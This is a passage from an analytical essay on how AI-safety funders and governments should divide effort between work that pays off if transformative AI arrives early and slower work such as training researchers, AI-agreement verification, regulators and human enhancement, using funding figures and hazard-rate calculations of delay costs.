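Slow work can be left out even if nobody decides to exclude it. In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that funders who consider one kind of work more important than another tend to put everything into the first. This is reasonable for a single funder, since each has limited time to compare options. But funders rarely check what others support, partly because nobody has written down the whole portfolio. If they all make the same choice, the second kind of work gets almost nothing.

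Suppose ten funders have $10 million each. Fast work produces 3 units of benefit per million dollars for the first $50 million, and 1 unit per million after that, because the best projects already have money. Slow work produces 2 units per million for the first $20 million. If all ten funders choose fast work, they produce 200 units. If two of them choose slow work instead, the total rises to 220. Funders who all choose fast work because it has the best projects are wrongly assuming that the next $10 million will do as much good there as the first.

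Funders could avoid this mistake by publishing their plans and asking what others intend to support. The example does not show that slow work actually deserves more money, since that depends on how good the remaining fast projects are. Benson-Tilsen works on reprogenetics and says his essay collects arguments for one side. His reasoning applies to any work that most funders rank second, including fast work.

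Near-term work is also easier to imagine in detail. Greenblatt counts this as an advantage, because thinking about a concrete situation may help people avoid some common biases. A team preparing for 2028 can name the likely companies, officials and types of AI, which a team preparing for 2045 can't do. The 2045 plan will look vague by comparison, even if the work is just as valuable.

Embarrassment may also keep some ideas out of these plans. Benson-Tilsen calls enhancement somewhat taboo, and the *AI 2040* author's reluctance to discuss it supports him. According to Astral Codex Ten, the *AI 2040* team moved its ideas about dividing up distant galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them strange. This can be good political judgement, but people who read only the main plan may conclude that the team rejected the missing ideas.

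### A hedge or a bet

Planners hedge against early arrival when they give it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it. If they neglect the possibility that AI comes late, they are betting on early arrival. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. He has seen many more appeals for work on very early arrival than on late arrival, but he is unsure because the full portfolio of work is hard to see.

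No one has made a complete count of how the field divides its effort between arrival dates, though Delaney suggested that someone do so. The available figures sort work by subject, and they support different conclusions.

- **Training.** With several large fellowships running, this part of the portfolio does not look neglected.
- **Verification.** The grants for secure chip hardware that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in 2024 came to $4.1 million, or 3 to 4% of that year's estimated philanthropic spending on AI safety.
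- **Enhancement.** The same fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is 24 times the total of the 2024 hardware grants and the maximum Longview offered in 2025. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and some alignment research takes many years. Verification may also have little funding because governments, its main customers, have not yet asked for it.

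The figures support Ord's suspicion that verification gets too little money, since it could help within five years and make a deliberate delay possible. They are weaker evidence that enhancement gets too little. Unless the hazard rate is low, even children conceived with today's methods will probably grow up too late to help, so a small share of the money might be right for enhancement. A funder who expects a very long ban would conclude that it should get more.

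Ord supports his case for slow work with the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. After 17 years, more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord estimates that the organisation has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. The example shows how large the payoff of a slow project can be, though many organisations from the same period never grew.

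A sensible portfolio can include people and plans that each cover only some arrival dates. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and that school students concentrate on later dates, even if they all share the same forecast. The first group can act now, whereas many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Delaney adds that anyone who expects the Trump administration to ignore advice on AI safety may achieve more by preparing for a later government.

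A plan for an AI company in 2027 can therefore reasonably omit doctoral programmes and human enhancement. A philanthropist who funds the whole field has less justification for omitting them, because they may have no other funder.

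## What a late start costs in each case

A funder who skips a slow investment today can still start it in a few years. How much the funder loses by waiting depends on how long the work takes, how much of it must be done in sequence, and whether the result keeps its value until AI arrives. The table compares the six cases, with separate rows for research fields and scientific panels because they mature at very different speeds. The maturity times come from real examples or published estimates, while the last two columns are rougher judgements.

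| Case | Maturity time | Serial time | What money or AI could shorten | Yearly spending | Value if AI arrives by 2030 | Decay while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training safety researchers | 3–4 years to useful research, 10 to lead a team | Most of it | Money can recruit people who already have some of the skills | $25 million at one organisation, Kairos; no published total | Some, from trainees' first research | People leave, and AI may take over their tasks |
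| Verifying the nuclear test ban | 10 years for the science, 38 to a treaty | Waiting for test data and for governments | Money bought instruments and stations | About $18 million in the early 1960s | Not applicable | Slow, if governments maintain the stations |
| Verifying AI agreements | Months for simple devices, 5 years or more for the rest | 2–5 years to design secure chips and replace old ones | Money can buy test clusters, and AI could help design devices | $4.1 million in one 2024 grant round; no published total | Some, from early taps and sensors | Fast for detectors, slow for chip registers |
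| Technical regulators | 3 years to hire staff, 11 to settle a rule in court | Cases and appeals | Money can speed up hiring | $10 million in the US, £60 million or more in the UK | Some, from staff who can test models | Politicians may weaken or abolish them |
| New research fields | About 7 years | Working out the questions before teaching them | Money can pay for fellowships, and AI might finish the research | No published total | Little | Slow |
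| Scientific panels | 1 year to a first report, perhaps decades to a treaty | Negotiations between governments | AI could speed up drafting | No published total | Some, from short briefs | Reports go out of date within months |
| Human intelligence enhancement | 21 years with today's methods, about 31 with stronger ones | About 21 years | AI could speed up the development of methods | $2–4 million in one 2026 grant round | None | Slow, though the children may choose other careers |

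### What governments and donors spend now

DSIT, the British science and technology department, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is half of what the institute was already due to get over the next four years.

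The American bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money. Roll Call reports that the bill also limits how many technical experts the centre can hire. Its sponsor proposed removing the limit and raising the budget to $100 million, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2024 figure is higher than the $110–130 million that *Field Building Analysis* gives for all philanthropists in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 giving by 13 funders, totaling about $1.85 billion, though this total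 counts some money twice.

Some of this funding pays for training. Coefficient Giving gave $50 million over two years to Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field. The enhancement round is at most about 0.2% of the 2026 total. Money was probably the tightest limit on the number of safety researchers in 2024, but Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time.

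### The price of a five-year delay

Suppose a project takes T years and starts d years late. The delay matters only if AI arrives after the project would have finished on time but before it finishes late, which means between year T and year T + d. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of this is:

Loss = (1 − h)^T − (1 − h)^(T + d)

For a 20-year project at a 5% hazard rate, starting five years late lowers the chance of finishing in time from 35.8% to 27.7%, a loss of 8.1 percentage points. The table gives the loss from a five-year delay for several maturity times.

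| Maturity time | Example | Loss at 5% hazard rate | Loss at 10% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Hiring a regulator's technical staff | 19.4 points | 29.9 points |
| 5 years | Developing verification technology | 17.5 points | 24.2 points |
| 10 years | Training someone to lead a research team | 13.5 points | 14.3 points |
| 20 years | Raising a child to adulthood | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |
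| 31 years | Developing a stronger enhancement method and raising the first children | 4.6 points | 1.6 points |

By this measure, delay hurts short projects most. A 20-year project loses less at the higher hazard rate because it would probably have finished too late anyway.

However, a late start reduces every project's expected value by the same percentage, regardless of how long the project takes to mature. A five-year delay reduces expected value by 23% at a 5% hazard rate and 41% at 10%, because those are the chances that AI arrives during the five years. If a funder can start only one of two projects now, the one with the higher expected value is therefore the better choice, however long it takes.

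A constant hazard rate also means that waiting does not improve a project's prospects. At a 10% hazard rate, a 20-year project started now has a 12% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If AI has not arrived by 2032, a project started then will have the same chance, so any project that would be worth its cost in 2032 is already worth it today.

### If AI arrives in 2045

A late start can destroy all of a project's value if the project would otherwise have finished shortly before AI arrived. Suppose AI arrives at the start of 2045. A 15-year project begun at the start of 2026 is ready in 2041 and has four years of use. If it begins in 2031, it is ready in 2046, a year after AI arrives.

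A ten-year project loses less from the same delay. It is ready in 2041 instead of 2036, so it has four years of use instead of nine. A three-year project has 11 years of use instead of 16. A 20-year project loses nothing, because it would have missed the date even if it had begun in 2026.

By the late 1960s, seismologists had solved most of the scientific problem of verifying a nuclear test ban, so taking five years longer would not have affected the 1996 treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts had much less time to spare, because its third worldwide trial began in the middle of the negotiations. If the group had started five years later and worked at the same pace, that trial would have begun in 2000, after the US Senate had rejected the treaty.

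### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats unfinished work as worthless, so it understates the loss from delay for projects that are useful before they are finished. Suppose a ten-year project produces a tenth of its full benefit for each year of work completed before AI arrives. At a 10% hazard rate, its expected value is 59% of the full benefit if it starts now and 35% if it starts five years late. The loss is 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for a project that produces nothing until it is finished.

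It also assumes that a late project takes as long as an early one, but better AI could shorten the work. If a ten-year project took seven years by 2032, a five-year delay would postpone its completion by two years, and the loss at a 10% hazard rate would fall from 14.3 points to 6.6. The time saved would be greater for verification engineering than for projects that depend on court decisions or on children growing up.

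Organisations may also be unable to catch up by spending more later. Coefficient Giving argues that they need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Kairos, a well-funded organisation, doubled in size in six months and plans to do so again in the next six. AI verification has grown much more slowly. Amodo traces the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3 came out. Six years later, verification hardware exists only as small pilots.

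Finally, a funder who waits learns something about the arrival date. The forecaster who considers hazard rates of 10% and 2% equally likely gives a 20-year project started now a 39% chance of finishing in time. If five years pass without transformative AI, that chance rises to 45% for a project started then. A funder who needs at least a 42% chance to justify the cost should wait.

Waiting still lowers the project's value for anyone who would start it at either time. Seen from today, a five-year delay reduces the 20-year project's chance of paying off from 39% to 34%, a loss of 14% of its value. A three-year project would lose 23% from the same delay. When the hazard rate is uncertain, postponing a long project loses a somewhat smaller share of its value than postponing a short one, because long projects get most of their value from the possibility that the rate is low.

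### Where the cases differ most

Verification technology and regulators are useful across the widest range of AI arrival dates. Both can do some good within three years and much more within ten, and both could help governments delay AI. Harack and colleagues add that early research makes later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk, so a late start could make agreements more expensive and riskier as well as delay them.

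Governments may also suddenly want verification. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to deep and fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they think a disaster or near miss involving AI might do the same. Engineers would then have to offer whatever they had ready, even if transformative AI were still many years away. Work on secure chips would need to start before such a crisis, while whistleblower programmes could start afterwards.

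Delay does little harm to some parts of verification. A detector built for the chips of 2027 will probably be obsolete by 2045, so postponing it loses almost nothing if transformative AI arrives that late. A chip register that starts in 2032 will miss the chips sold in the previous five years, which matters a great deal if AI arrives in 2035 but very little if it arrives in 2045.

Political decay reduces the benefit of founding a regulator early. At a 5% yearly risk of abolition, a regulator founded in January 2027 has a 40% chance of surviving until the start of 2045, while one founded in January 2032 has a 51% chance. If the older body survives, it will have five more years of cases and court rulings. That head start would matter much more if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, when the younger body would have little experience or none.

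Researchers also face the risk that AI learns to do their work before it transforms the world. Suppose transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and AI has a separate 5% chance each year of taking over the work a trainee is preparing for. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is almost 10%. The trainee then has a 36% chance of finishing ten years of training before either happens, compared with 60% under the first risk alone. Starting five years late reduces the training's expected value by 40%, instead of 23%.

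Of these investments, enhancement needs AI to arrive the latest. If the hazard rate is constant, delaying a 31-year project by five years lowers the chance that it finishes before AI arrives by at most about 5.5 percentage points, which happens at a rate of about 3% a year. The delay could matter far more under a temporary ban on AI development. If a ban lasted until 2060, children born in 2038 would have two years to work as adults before it ended, while children born five years later would turn 20 three years after it ended.

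### What slow work costs if AI arrives by 2030

Starting slow investments early takes people and money away from urgent work. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. If transformative AI follows soon afterwards, people who spent the two years before 2029 on a 20-year project will have contributed almost nothing.

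Suppose 100 people could work on urgent problems from January 2027, but 20 of them do slow work instead. By the end of 2030, the urgent work has lost 80 of 400 person-years, or 20%. Its results probably fall by less than 20%, because people are still working on the most important tasks. If results grow with the square root of effort, they fall by 11%.

This loss matters most if AI arrives by the end of 2030. The chance of that is 34% at a 10% hazard rate and 19% at a 5% hazard rate. The table shows how valuable the finished slow work would have to be to make up for the loss, as a share of what all 100 people could have achieved on urgent problems.

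| Maturity time of the slow work | 10% hazard rate | 5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 3% |
| 20 years | 30% | 5% |

Many good projects could meet these thresholds, but the thresholds are optimistic. They are based on the assumption that the urgent work would be useless after 2030, whereas Greenblatt expects much of it to remain useful. They also include no extra leverage for work if transformative AI arrives early, and they leave out the slow project's costs after 2030.

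One reader of Forethought's essay thought people were not preparing well for early arrival even now. He saw too little work on delaying AI, and many people studying problems other than alignment without asking how anyone could solve them in time. If he is right, some of the effort aimed at early arrival would be better directed at verification, which could make a delay possible. Another reader doubted that urgent work is harmless if AI arrives late, arguing that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

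For large donors, the staff time a slow project takes may matter more than the money. A job advertisement for Coefficient Giving, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, a grantmaker who spends a month assessing a $3 million enhancement programme delays about $2.5 million of other grants. Small slow projects therefore take up more of a donor's resources than their budgets suggest, unless outside experts can assess them.

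### Choosing a career, a portfolio or a policy

Each person has only one career to commit. A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that college students could abandon their studies for an emergency effort to stop dangerous AI, but only once. At an annual hazard rate of 10%, a student who did this in January 2027 would have a 66% chance of reaching the end of 2030 before transformative AI arrived. At 5%, the chance would be 81%. In that case, the student might have to compete with people who had finished their degrees.

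Age matters too, because a 20-year-old who starts training now will be 38 in 2045, with most of a career still ahead, while a 50-year-old official will be 68 and probably retired. The official therefore has much more reason to work on things that help within ten years.

Individuals can reduce the risk by choosing training that is also useful in the short term. A computer scientist who learns to test AI models could join a safety team, a verification project or a regulator within a few years, and could still lead one of them in 2045. But people can put too much weight on flexibility. In the interview *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact as a common mistake. Someone who is unusually good at long theoretical research may do more good by specialising in it, even if there is a considerable chance of finishing too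 late.

A funder can support work suited to several possible arrival dates at once. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams divide their work between early and late arrival. A large funder can also accept a high risk of failure in any one slow project because it has others.

Funders can limit their losses by paying for slow projects in stages. Suppose a 20-year project needs $2 million a year for its first five years and $50 million a year after that. A funder who starts now will have spent $10 million by 2032 and can then decide whether to continue. At a 10% annual hazard rate, there is a 41% chance that AI arrives first and the $10 million is wasted. Waiting until 2032 would avoid that risk but delay the project by five years. Early cell biology for enhancement and designs for secure chips may fit this pattern.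 Fellowships do not, because they cost about as much per person in the first year as in the tenth.

Governments have the least reason to choose between early and late arrival, because they can afford to prepare for both. Five years of IFP's full $84 million budget for CAISI would cost $420 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 alone. Governments can also pass laws, defend them in court and negotiate treaties, and nobody else can do this for them if they start late.

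Politicians may still wait, because they bear the burden now and a later government gets most of the benefit. Ord expects many ministers to hear that the date is uncertain and choose whichever forecast suits them. In his essay for Forethought, he compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A government could make the same mistake with an early forecast, by expecting AI within two years and deciding that passing a law or training inspectors would take too long.

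AI companies could start some of this work without waiting for governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the US government gets involved.
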